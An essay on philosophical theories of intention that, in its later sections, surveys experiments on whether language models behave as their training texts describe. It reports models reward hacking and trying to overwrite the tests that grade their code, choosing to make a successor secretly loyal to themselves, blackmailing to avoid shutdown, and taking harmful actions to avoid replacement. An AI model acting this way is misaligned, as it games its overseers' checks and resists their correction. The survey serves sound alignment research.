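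Cognitivism explains all of these facts with one assumption, whereas its critics have to appeal to a rule of conversation, an inference and a capacity to plan under uncertainty. But people plainly have all three anyway. The arguments give cognitivism some support, but not much if there are serious objections to it.

### Desires, judgements and plans

Michael Ridge and Neil Sinhababu have revived Davidson's early project of reducing intention to desire and means-end belief. On this view, Petra's intention to fly to Paris is roughly her desire to be there and her belief that flying will get her there. Sinhababu's version, as Marušić and Schwenkler describe it, sets the desire in a network of beliefs about how she will act. The view is attractive because it explains intention using only beliefs and desires, which a theory of the mind needs anyway. It also easily explains why intentions move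 people to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, at least in the sense of being disposed to try.

Marušić and Schwenkler object that a desire doesn't settle what to do, so Petra could long for Paris and still sensibly plan to be elsewhere. Where Sinhababu's version does capture the commitment in an intention, they think the beliefs account for it, not the desire. A defender of the reduction could reply that a desire is an intention only if it is stronger than competing desires. Bratman thinks even that is not enough, because Petra might want to go to Paris more than anything else and still be undecided, in which case she wouldn't have started arranging her other plans around the trip.

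Davidson later came to think that an intention is an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable, which is a judgement about value rather than about what will happen. Bratman objected using the example of Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay. If intending to take a bale means judging it better than the other, nobody could decide between them, though people make such choices all the time. If it only means judging the bale no worse, then someone who knows she can take just one would count as intending to take both. People also act against their own judgements, like a smoker who concludes that she ought to quit but lights another cigarette.

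Bratman concluded that Davidson had overlooked what intentions are for. In his planning theory, intentions are settled attitudes that he calls "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", where a pro-attitude is a favourable attitude towards doing something, such as a desire. An ordinary desire only influences what a person does, while an intention controls it unless something intervenes. An intention also limits which options a person needs to consider. Once Petra intends to be in Paris on Friday, she needn't consider invitations to dinner in New York that night, because her plans have to be consistent with each other and with what she believes.

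According to Bratman, plans let people decide in advance what to do in situations where they will have no time to think, or will think badly. Plans also let people carry out projects that take months and coordinate with other people. None of these benefits seems to require that a plan be a belief.

Marušić and Schwenkler call Bratman's theory "deeply cognitivist" because, on his theory, a person's intentions and beliefs should fit together into a consistent model of her future. We can rationally imagine that it is raining while believing that it is sunny, because imagining something false is not a mistake. Marušić and Schwenkler infer that if it is irrational for intentions to conflict with beliefs, truth must be the standard for both.

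This inference seems too quick. A household budget should be consistent with what the family believes about its income, but a budget isn't a belief about what the family will spend. It has to fit the facts because otherwise the family couldn't follow it. Bratman can say the same about plans, and he originally defended the consistency requirement on the grounds that meeting it helps people get what they want.

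The Encyclopedia raises a different objection, which favours cognitivism. It isn't clear why doing something intentionally now should always involve a plan, and Bratman allows that there can be intentional action without intention. But then it is unclear what intentional action and intentions for the future have in common. Cognitivists say that both involve belief, but this answer depends on whether people always have such beliefs when they act.

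### Clark's middle position

Clark agrees with cognitivists that intending requires a belief, but agrees with their opponents that an intention is not a belief. Suppose you are about to open a door and let out a cat you don't know is there. You are going to let the cat out, but you don't intend to. Clark takes such cases to show that intending to do something entails believing that you will do it. Strictly, they show only that you must have some idea that you will. Levy suggests it might be enough to believe that you might do it.

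The belief must also be of the right kind. Clark thinks that intending to do something requires a directive answer to the question of whether you will do it. A student who decides to fail her exam has a directive answer, because she is settling the matter herself, whereas a student who forecasts that she will fail has a receptive answer, because she is trying to find out whether she will.

Grice had a similar theory, but he thought that a person who intends to do something infers that she will do it from the fact that she is in a state of "willing" it. Clark's counterexample is an employee who longs to tell off her badly behaved boss. She doesn't intend to, because she needs the job. But she knows that she lacks self-control, and concludes from the strength of her desire that sooner or later she will. She meets Grice's conditions for intending the outburst, but she only predicts it.

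Clark argues that even a directive belief is not enough for an intention, using an example from Sarah Paul based on Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. Anna thinks about her reputation and her children and decides to end her affair with Vronsky. Anyone who understood her passion for him and her loathing of her husband could tell that she won't even try. According to Clark, she believes that she will end the affair, but she isn't going to end it, so she doesn't intend to. He identifies an intention with the state of being going to do something, in the sense in which a pot of pasta was going to boil over until someone turned down the heat, but only when the person also has the directive belief.

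Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, replies with an example from Marshall Bierson. You have decided to drive to the beach, and you don't know that the only bridge has long been closed. You surely intend to go, but it is hard to see how you could be going to go. Clark could say that you were still heading that way. Schwenkler points out that this sounds right only in retrospect. If I know about the bridge, I can't say today that you are going to go to the beach, only that you intend to or think you will.

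That is a good objection to Clark's account of what an intention is, but it doesn't help with Anna, who seems to have the belief without the intention. Schwenkler denies that she has the belief, or at least that she holds it strongly. Someone who claims to trust a friend but won't rely on him when it matters trusts him only weakly. Anna's case is similar. When the time comes to leave Vronsky, she receives no new evidence and thinks of no new reasons to stay. She just realises that she isn't going to leave him. He argues that if she can give up her belief so easily, it was weak all along, and her intention was exactly as weak.

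Clark had anticipated this reply. If Anna anxiously asked a friend whether she was doing the right thing, that would suggest she was unsure, but he stipulates that she shows no such signs. Schwenkler's description of the crucial moment is also questionable, because if Anna finds herself buying tickets for a trip with Vronsky, that *is* new evidence about what she will do.

The bigger problem is that the reply assumes a strong belief that one will act requires a commitment to acting. If that is right, no one can have the belief without the motivation, and strong cognitivism is safe from examples like Anna's. But a defender of belief-plus-desire psychology will say that Schwenkler has put the desire into the belief. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that belief can involve motivation and emotion, and argue that philosophers have already had to give up the picture of belief as purely intellectual.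 Even so, the claim that intentions are beliefs is less surprising if beliefs can involve motivation and emotion.

### Intending what one doubts one will do

The best-known objection to cognitivism is that people sometimes intend to do things without believing that they will. Davidson describes a man who presses hard on a sheet of paper to make ten carbon copies, but doubts that the impression is going through to the last sheet. If it is, he is intentionally making ten copies, though he doesn't believe that he is. Bratman gives an example about a future action. He intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that once he gets on his bicycle he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and ride straight past. If he thought about it, he would be agnostic about whether he will stop.

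Harman and Velleman suggest that in cases like these the person intends only to try. This is plausible for some cases, such as a climber who doubts she will reach the summit, but it doesn't fit Bratman's case well. As Holton remarks, nothing is blocking his way to the bookstore, so there is nothing for him to try to get past. And if he forgets about the bookstore, he won't try to stop there either, so he has no more reason to believe that he will try than that he will succeed. The suggestion also implies that someone who tries and fails has done what she intended, which seems wrong.

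Another reply applies only to actions already in progress. A person can be crossing the road even if a car is about to hit her, and perhaps the copier can likewise know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will end up with ten. This reply doesn't help with the bookstore case, because Bratman hasn't started doing anything yet.

Marušić and Schwenkler say instead that intentions can be partial in the same ways as beliefs. An intention may be weak, like that of Annie, who intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix. It may also have conditions that normally go without saying. They adopt a formula from the philosopher Luca Ferrero:

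x intends to [PRE P₁, P₂, … Pₘ] (φ IF C₁, C₂, … Cₙ)

Here φ is the action. The Ps are preconditions, without which x couldn't do it, and the Cs are restrictive conditions, without which x would choose not to. Petra intends to fly to Paris on the precondition that the airline is not on strike, and on the restrictive condition that she doesn't have the flu. She may be unsure whether she will fly, but she fully believes that she will fly if these conditions hold, and this conditional belief is her intention. Bratman's precondition is that his attention doesn't lapse. A basketball player who intends to make a free throw but often misses has the precondition that he doesn't shoot the ball wrongly.

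The airline strike is a convincing case, since Petra might well mention it. The basketball player is a harder one. If his precondition is that he doesn't shoot in a way that misses, he believes something close to "I will make the shot unless I miss it". Everyone in the arena believes that, and so would a player with no intention of scoring. Marušić and Schwenkler can answer that, unlike the spectators, he holds the belief because making the shot is worthwhile. But then he counts as intending to make the shot almost entirely because of his reasons for the belief, rather than because of what he believes will happen.

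Setiya weakens the claim in another way. He imagines a man recovering from paralysis who tries to clench a fist behind his back, under anaesthetic, without being sure that he can. If the man is clenching it, he seems to be doing so intentionally. Setiya therefore allows that forming an intention may only make a person more confident than he would otherwise be. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it would also hold if people inferred from their decisions that they are likely to carry them out, so it gives us less reason to think that the intention itself is a belief.

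Clark thinks the bookstore example is compatible with his view. If you ask Bratman whether he will stop, he can truthfully say that he doesn't know, meaning that he has no receptive answer. But he can't say that he is still making up his mind, because he has the directive answer that he will stop. If he rides past, he will have been wrong. Clark admits that it is surprising for someone to believe something in one way while being agnostic about it in another. A critic might go further and say that this "directive belief" behaves so much like what Bratman calls an intention that the two differ only in name.

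### Reasons for acting and reasons for believing

Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intentions with beliefs was that reasons for intending to do something are generally quite different from reasons for believing that one will do it. The two students who say they will fail the exam illustrate this difference.

Velleman replied that the two kinds of reason are not ultimately different. Marušić and Schwenkler accept the difference but deny that it counts against their view, because they think a belief about what is up to us can rest on the worth of the act instead of on evidence. Grice called decisions of this sort licensed wishful thinking. This is a serious objection to the claim that such beliefs could be justified, but not to the claim that they exist.

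Their answer does let them distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. Petra knows that her flight will contribute to global warming, and she may have weighed this before deciding to go, but she doesn't intend to contribute to it. She believes that she will buy a ticket because buying one is a means to getting to Paris, so that belief has a place in her scheme of means and ends. Her belief that she will pollute has no place in that scheme and rests instead on evidence about what aeroplanes do.

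Ratoff's radical cognitivism, by contrast, reduces practical reason to theoretical reason, so that a person's reasons for acting are themselves a kind of evidence about what she will do. On this view, people's instinct to expect the future to resemble the past is ultimately what moves them to act.

The main attraction is simplicity. If intentions reduce to beliefs, we need only one kind of mental state and one set of norms. Ratoff also notes that some cognitive scientists, such as Karl Friston, think all the mind does is make predictions and reduce their errors. Taken at face value, that theory seems to imply radical cognitivism, though not everyone who works on it agrees.

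An obvious test is a person who decides to break with her past. A woman who has smoked for twenty years and never managed to stop has excellent evidence that she will smoke tomorrow. Yet she can decide tonight to stop, and her decision doesn't look like a poor forecast. Ratoff might say that she also has evidence that she acts to protect her health, and predicts that she will do so again. But it would be odd if she could decide to stop only when that evidence outweighed the rest. Marušić and Schwenkler can treat her record as a difficulty she can prepare for, like the hills on the marathon course.

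### Why we must intend the means

If Petra intends to be in Paris on Friday and knows that she can get there only by buying a ticket, she is irrational if she neither intends to buy one nor gives up the trip. Philosophers call this requirement means-end coherence. Harman, Setiya and the philosopher Jacob Ross think that cognitivism can explain it. Setiya starts from a requirement on beliefs, which Levy quotes and which comes to this:

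Suppose you intend to do E, and you believe that you will do E only if you do M because you now intend to do M. Then rationality requires you to believe that you will do M because you now intend to.

In Petra's case, E is being in Paris and M is buying a ticket. According to cognitivism, her intention involves the belief that she will be in Paris. She also believes that she will be there only if she now intends to buy a ticket and buys one because of that intention. It follows that she will buy one because she now intends to. If she doesn't believe this, she fails to draw an obvious conclusion from her own beliefs, which is a fault in theoretical reasoning. Similarly, someone who intends to be in Paris and in New York at the same time has beliefs that can't all be true.

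Bratman objects that this shows only that Petra should believe that she will buy a ticket, whereas means-end coherence requires her to *intend* to buy one. Setiya's wording partly answers this, because it requires her to believe that she will buy the ticket as a result of intending to. But Petra might sincerely and wrongly believe that she intends to buy the ticket, as Anna may wrongly believe that she has resolved to end her affair. Petra's beliefs would then be consistent, but she would still lack an intention that she needs. Whether this can happen depends on whether Clark or Schwenkler is right about Anna.

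This explanation is also in tension with one of the replies to Bratman's bookstore example. Suppose that, as Setiya allows, an intention may involve only extra confidence. Petra thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will be in Paris on Friday night and a 10 per cent chance that she will be in New York. She then forms an intention to be in each city, and both figures rise to 45 per cent. Her intentions are incompatible, but her confidence is coherent because the figures add up to only 90 per cent. So the weaker the belief that intending requires, the less the consistency of belief can explain why intentions must be consistent.

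Not all cognitivists need the explanation to succeed. Marušić and Schwenkler agree with Bratman that the requirements on intentions don't derive from requirements on beliefs, because they want to keep practical and theoretical reasoning distinct.

Bratman's own explanation has problems too. He can't say that intending to go to Paris gives Petra an extra reason to buy a ticket, because then a foolish decision could help justify itself. He originally argued that people who keep their plans coherent do better in the long run. But a habit that is useful in general may not be rational to follow on every occasion. He has since argued that coherence is part of governing one's own life, which is valuable in itself. He also argues that the requirement to be coherent only rules out a combination of attitudes, so Petra can satisfy it either by buying the ticket or by giving up on Paris.

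Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny suspect that no such requirement exists. If Petra has good reason to go to Paris, she has good reason to buy a ticket, and if she doesn't buy one, she is ignoring that reason. If she has no good reason to go, her mistake was intending to go. On that view, cognitivists and planning theorists have no requirement to explain.

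## Do language models come to behave as their training texts say they behave?

Orla, the assistant that gives temperatures in Celsius because of what news articles reported about it, is an invented example, but since 2023 researchers have trained real models on descriptions of how a system behaves and checked whether the models then behave that way. These experiments can show that a description caused the behavior it describes, which is necessary for a self-fulfilling belief, but they can't by themselves show that a model has a belief about its own behavior.

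Training texts rarely address the model as "you". *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medication every day. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a text about a named chatbot, or about AI systems in general, should affect how a model behaves only if something connects the model with the system described. In most of the experiments, the prompt makes this connection by telling the model which system to write as.

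### Chatbots known only from descriptions

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots with different habits. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers questions incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with the country's calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model, on descriptions of these chatbots but not on any of their replies. Then they gave it prompts that named Pangolin and asked something like "What's the weather like today?", without mentioning German. To answer as Pangolin would, the model had to use information from its training that wasn't in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

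At first, the model failed to behave like the chatbots described in its training texts. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it did what the chatbot would do in at most 6 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent before training. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their automated scoring.

They then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked that none showed a chatbot doing its task. With these paraphrases, the model scored 17 per cent. They also added sample replies from three other chatbots, in case the model needed to learn that descriptions of chatbots predict what chatbots do. Without paraphrases, the sample replies didn't raise the score above the 2 per cent baseline.

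Berglund and colleagues leave open why paraphrases help, but they noticed that training a model on a sentence like "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" doesn't make it more likely to produce his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". A model can apparently learn to reproduce a sentence without learning the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. People can usually act on what they hear without hearing it phrased in 300 different ways.

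Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-1 family, partly because they are better at the tasks themselves, even when the prompt explains what to do. But the smallest models learned to describe each chatbot's behavior about as accurately as the largest did, though they rarely behaved that way when writing as that chatbot. So a model can learn a description well enough to repeat it without the description having much effect on how it behaves.

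In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only an assistant made by Latent, a fictitious company, and separate training texts stated that Latent had released Pangolin. The best average score was 9 per cent. With one wording of the prompt, though, GPT-3 models answered most of the questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the fact that Latent released Pangolin with the fact that Pangolin replies in German.

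The clearest evidence of causation comes from an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The prompt was written for Pangolin and asked, in English, for a film review. The reward for a reply *y* was

R(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 × is_german(*y*)

Here sentiment(*y*) measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and is_german(*y*) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. So a model could earn about ten times as much by writing in German, but nothing in the prompt suggested it.

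Berglund and colleagues put two versions of a LLaMA model through this training. The only difference was that they had removed all descriptions of Pangolin from the control's earlier training texts. After 500 steps, the model trained on those descriptions replied in German 88 per cent of the time, and its average reward reached 9.16. The control did not learn to get the bonus for German, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. These averages come from 50 runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

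Presumably the descriptions led the model to reply in German occasionally, and rewarding those replies made them more frequent. By the end, the behaviour no longer depended on the description, and the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

The experiment therefore shows that a description of a named chatbot can cause a model to behave like that chatbot when the prompt tells it to. It doesn't show that the model took itself to be Pangolin. A novelist who knows that her character speaks German will write his lines in German without needing any view about herself.

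### Inferring one's own name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closer to testing first-person beliefs by asking models who they were. They tested whether a model that had learned about several chatbots could tell from its own replies which one it was. This would be abduction, or inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained.

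They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 300 questions and answers describing Pangolin and two other chatbots. Their version of Albatross says only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, while Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which the assistant had replied in the style of one of these chatbots, and asked what its name was and how it behaves. Without such a conversation, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 per cent of the time. After one or more replies in German, it did so at least 84 per cent of the time.

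This worked only for Pangolin, and only in the larger model. GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after a conversation full of vowels than after no conversation. Imran and colleagues considered whether the other names were harder to produce because they take up more tokens. But GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour than the other chatbots' behaviour, which the length of a name wouldn't explain. One success in six combinations of model and chatbot is weak evidence for a general ability.

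In that experiment the model went from conduct to a name, the reverse of the Orla example. Imran and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions affected conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers in which the share of words beginning with vowels rose from 30 to 40 per cent in the first round to over 90 per cent in the last. The model that had learned the descriptions was using such words half the time after four rounds, whereas a control took all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

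The descriptions seem to have made Axolotl's way of talking easier to learn. But the control had not been fine-tuned on any descriptions, so the extra fine-tuning itself, rather than what the descriptions said about Axolotl, might have made the difference. It did make the model's answers shorter, for example. A control trained only on descriptions of Pangolin and Albatross would have been more informative.

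The model's use of the name Axolotl mostly declined after the second round, although its use of vowels began to rise sharply only in the fourth. By the sixth round, it used the name less than it had before the first. If it talked like Axolotl because it took itself to be Axolotl, it should have used the name more as it talked more like Axolotl. Imran and colleagues suggest that it may have been forgetting its earlier training. But it kept talking like Axolotl, so by then its behavior can't have depended much on the name.

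They propose two explanations for GPT-4o's success with Pangolin. The model may have silently inferred from the German replies that it was a chatbot that answers in German, and from this that it was Pangolin. Or training may have associated the name with the description, so that German text made the model produce the name without any inference. They point out that only a model that reasons in steps should be able to say which chatbot would *not* have written the replies.

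### Documents about Claude and cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports a similar experiment on a real system, Anthropic's Claude. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive phone review might exaggerate the phone's features and omit faults users have reported.

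Hu and colleagues generated two large sets of documents about fictional worlds. In one, Claude tries to do what users intend and never reward hacks. In the other, Claude aims above all to maximise its reward, and reward hacks whenever it can. Neither set contains examples of reward hacking. Words related to it are about equally common in both, so any difference in their effects probably comes from what they say about Claude rather than their vocabulary.

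| Model | Reward hacking before the documents | After documents in which Claude reward hacks | After documents in which Claude never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The descriptions did cause some of the behavior, but the effects were modest. One large model didn't reward hack more after training on documents in which Claude reward hacks, and Hu and colleagues couldn't explain why. Another model didn't reward hack less after training on documents in which Claude never reward hacks, perhaps because it was too weak to stay on task. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. A separate language model did the scoring, sometimes against vague criteria such as whether the writing was pretentious.

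It is less clear which part of the description had the effect. The documents predicted that Claude would reward hack, but they also described Claude as aiming to maximise reward, and reward hacking as the most efficient way to do so. Belief-plus-desire psychology explains action by exactly this combination of an aim and a belief about how to achieve it.

The models' written reasoning suggests that the aim of getting reward mattered. The largest model reasoned about getting reward in 0.5 per cent of cases before training on the documents, 7.3 per cent after training on those in which Claude reward hacks, and 2.2 per cent after training on those in which Claude never does. Hu and colleagues think the smaller rise occurred because some of the documents in which Claude never reward hacks claimed that doing what the user intends is the best way to maximise reward. A cleaner test of self-fulfilling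 belief would use documents that predict reward hacking without giving Claude any motive for it.

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models further training similar to what companies use to produce chatbots. The documents had made the model more likely to try to overwrite the tests that graded its code, though this was rare (0.09 per cent of cases, against 0.02 per cent without the documents). The further training removed this effect and nearly all of the increase in deception. Reward hacking remained slightly more common, but some of the differences may be noise. The improvement from the documents in which Claude never reward hacks survived reinforcement learning, but not fine-tuning on examples of good replies.

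The documents may still have left traces that these tests don't detect. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on helpful replies made reasoning about reward rare in all the models. Hu and colleagues then trained the models in a setting that rewarded both honest solutions and cheating. All of the models began to cheat more, but those that had learned that Claude engages in reward hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

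A sceptical essay, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, treats the study by Hu and colleagues as the clearest example of descriptions causing misalignment, which is conduct that goes against what a system's developers intend. But its authors expect descriptions to matter less over time, because developers are devoting a growing share of computing power to later stages of training. They admit that they know of no formal argument that a stage's share of computing power determines how much it shapes the system's values.

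### Changing how training texts portray AI in general

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights each, trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. One model learned from this text as it was. For another, they removed most text about AI, which was about 9 per cent of the total. For the last two, they kept the text about AI and added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

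The test prompts told each model that it was an AI assistant and offered it a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training texts | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
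|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect. It was just as strong in scenarios that the documents didn't cover, so the model can't simply have memorised the right answers. Billions of tokens about badly behaved AIs had much less effect. They raised the rate of bad actions from 45 to 51 per cent, about what the model would get by choosing at random between the two options in each question. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so a difference that small might not recur.

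If models simply came to do whatever their training texts describe AIs doing, both sets of documents should have had large effects. The documents about well-behaved AIs may have had a larger effect because they often describe a system that considers a bad action, decides against it, and gives its reasons. The model may have learned what is wrong with the bad actions as well as that AIs avoid them. If so, the documents changed its behavior partly by providing reasons for acting, which Marušić and Schwenkler think an intention must rest on, and not only by providing a prediction.

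Removing text about AI also reduced bad choices, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave somewhat worse. But the crude filter removed much of what the model might have learned about AI, as well as stories about evil machines, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of describing AIs as bad.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had learned about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had learned about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps a model that has already learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. The harm persisted in some other versions of the experiment,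 in which the documents came only towards the end of the original training.

*Alignment Pretraining* shows that training on texts about AIs in general can change what a model chooses when it is told in the prompt that it is an AI, but these choices were answers to multiple-choice questions.

#### A weak replication

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, while a third got neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but got no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

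On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues used, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents usually had about the same effect, and both copies trained on them behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. In tasks where the model had to act, such as writing code to pass impossible tests, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

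OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment of either kind may improve the model's conduct by making the subject more salient. If so, the documents affected its conduct, but what they said about how AIs behave hardly mattered, so the effect would not be self-fulfilment. OpenAI cautions that it tried only one type of document and that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

#### Descriptions combined with examples

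In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic obtained stronger results with different documents. They used texts about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. These texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The researchers report that such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. The texts are even further from bare predictions than the documents Tice and colleagues used, because they explain why some conduct is better and don't just report that Claude behaves well.

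Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. They think that under another name the model falls back on what it learned from its original training texts about how AIs behave. So whether the network is influenced by texts about Claude or by texts about AIs in general may depend on whom it is writing as.

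In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of describing a behaviour from the effect of training on examples of it. They trained two copies of a model on different documents about how the model should behave. The first copy's documents attributed a preference for certain cheeses to valuing affordability, and the second copy's documents attributed the same preference to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

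Since the conversations were the same, the difference must have come from the documents. But the documents had a weaker effect without the conversations about cheese. Li and colleagues also found that documents worked better when combined with examples, in their case to stop models from taking harmful actions to avoid being replaced. In one model, documents and examples together reduced the rate of such actions from 68 to 5 per cent, and neither alone reduced it nearly as much.

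In several of these experiments, a description affects behaviour mainly by changing what the model learns from later training. It led LLaMA to discover the reward for German, seems to have helped GPT-4o learn Axolotl's vowels, and determined what the model learned from the cheese conversations. A person's intention can usually affect what she does without further training, as when someone decides to leave town tomorrow and does so without practising first.

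### Conduct without inference

None of this shows what happens inside the network. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a simpler process in several related tasks than the term "out-of-context reasoning" suggests. The term suggests that a model recalls a fact about Pangolin and works out what to do.

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, or activations, which can be treated as a vector. Fine-tuning changes the activations. If *h*(*x*) is a layer's output for some text *x* before fine-tuning, its output afterwards is

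*h*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*) + *d*(*x*)

where *d*(*x*) is the change that the model has learned to make. One would expect a model that reasons about each prompt to make different changes for different texts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B and compared the changes using cosine similarity, a measure of whether two vectors point along the same line. It is close to 1 or −1 if they do and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The similarities were nearly always close to 1 or −1, even between a training example and an irrelevant passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In other words, the model had learned something close to

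*d*(*x*) ≈ *c*(*x*) × *v*

where *v* is a fixed vector and only the number *c*(*x*) depends on the text.

One of the tasks came from earlier research in which a model learns from examples to make either risky or safe choices, and is then asked to describe itself. When Wang and colleagues extracted the fixed vector from a model they had fine-tuned to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with it included "cautious", "lowering", terms for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, and the apparently unrelated "clarinet". They also found that training only a single vector to add to the activations worked about as well as the usual fine-tuning, or better.

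Their tentative explanation is that the original model already represents general concepts such as caution and uses them for many purposes. Fine-tuning finds a vector that pushes the activations towards the concept. The model then makes cautious choices and also calls itself cautious, without inferring either from the other.

If this is right, it is a problem for explanations that appeal to self-fulfilling belief. The same shift could cause both a model's cautious choices and its statement that it is cautious, so the statement could be accurate without causing the choices.

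A shift of this kind might also explain the Pangolin result. Training on descriptions of Pangolin might cause the network's activations to move towards German whenever the name appears. The network would then reply in German without using anything like a belief about what Pangolin does.

But Wang and colleagues didn't test models trained on descriptions of chatbots, and there are reasons to doubt that their explanation applies unchanged to such models. One constant shift can't make the same model speak German as Pangolin and give wrong answers as Albatross, so the shift would have to depend on the name. That is possible, since in two of their tasks Wang and colleagues added the vector only where a code name appeared. Berglund and colleagues' smallest models are harder to explain, because they could state what the chatbots do but rarely behaved that way themselves. If one shift produced both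 the statement and the behavior, the two should have appeared together more often.

Even a constant shift wouldn't rule out belief. A person's beliefs presumably consist in something physical too, and discovering that it was simple wouldn't show that she had no beliefs. But when a model acts as a text describes, the shift does weaken the inference that it does so *because* it believes the description. The panicking student also did what she expected to do, though her expectation was not an intention.

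## Is a learned self-description a belief, and is it more than a prediction?

If Orla replies in Celsius after training on articles that say it uses Celsius, the articles have affected its behavior. Calling the result a belief implies more. Someone who believes that Orla uses Celsius will say so however the question is worded. She can infer that a user in Boston may misread Orla's figures. She won't abandon the belief the first time someone contradicts her, and if she buys a thermometer to check Orla's forecasts, she will choose one marked in Celsius.

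The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four conditions that a state inside a language model must meet to be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- Accuracy: states of this kind are generally true, and their truth helps to explain the model's successes.
- Coherence: they fit together, so a model that represents a statement as true does not also represent its negation as true.
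- Uniformity: the model has such states about many different subjects.
- Use: they help to produce what the model writes.

A belief about one's own conduct can meet two of these conditions too easily. If a description leads a model to behave as described, the description becomes accurate, even if training left only a link between the name "Orla" and a unit. The description also helps to produce the model's replies, but that is what we want to explain, so it can't also be our evidence that the model has a belief. Better evidence would be the model using the description for something other than acting as described. For example, Orla might warn a second program that expects Fahrenheit to convert Orla's figures.

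### Believing what invented documents say

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold false statements that researchers have trained into them in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took a false statement for granted. One set of documents claimed that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, which is 100 degrees too hot. Hu and colleagues used much the same technique, with documents that described Claude as a reward hacker.

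Some of the tests were direct questions about the false statement. In others, a model had to use it, for example to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The fine-tuned models usually answered as if the false statement were true. Most kept to it when the prompt warned them that they had just learned something false and told them to reason from first principles, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Models that had only read the false statement in their prompt also used it in these tasks, but often gave it up when warned or argued with.

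Obvious falsehoods were harder to instil. One model was taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It used the cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that included it. If a physics student did this, we probably wouldn't know what to say she believed.

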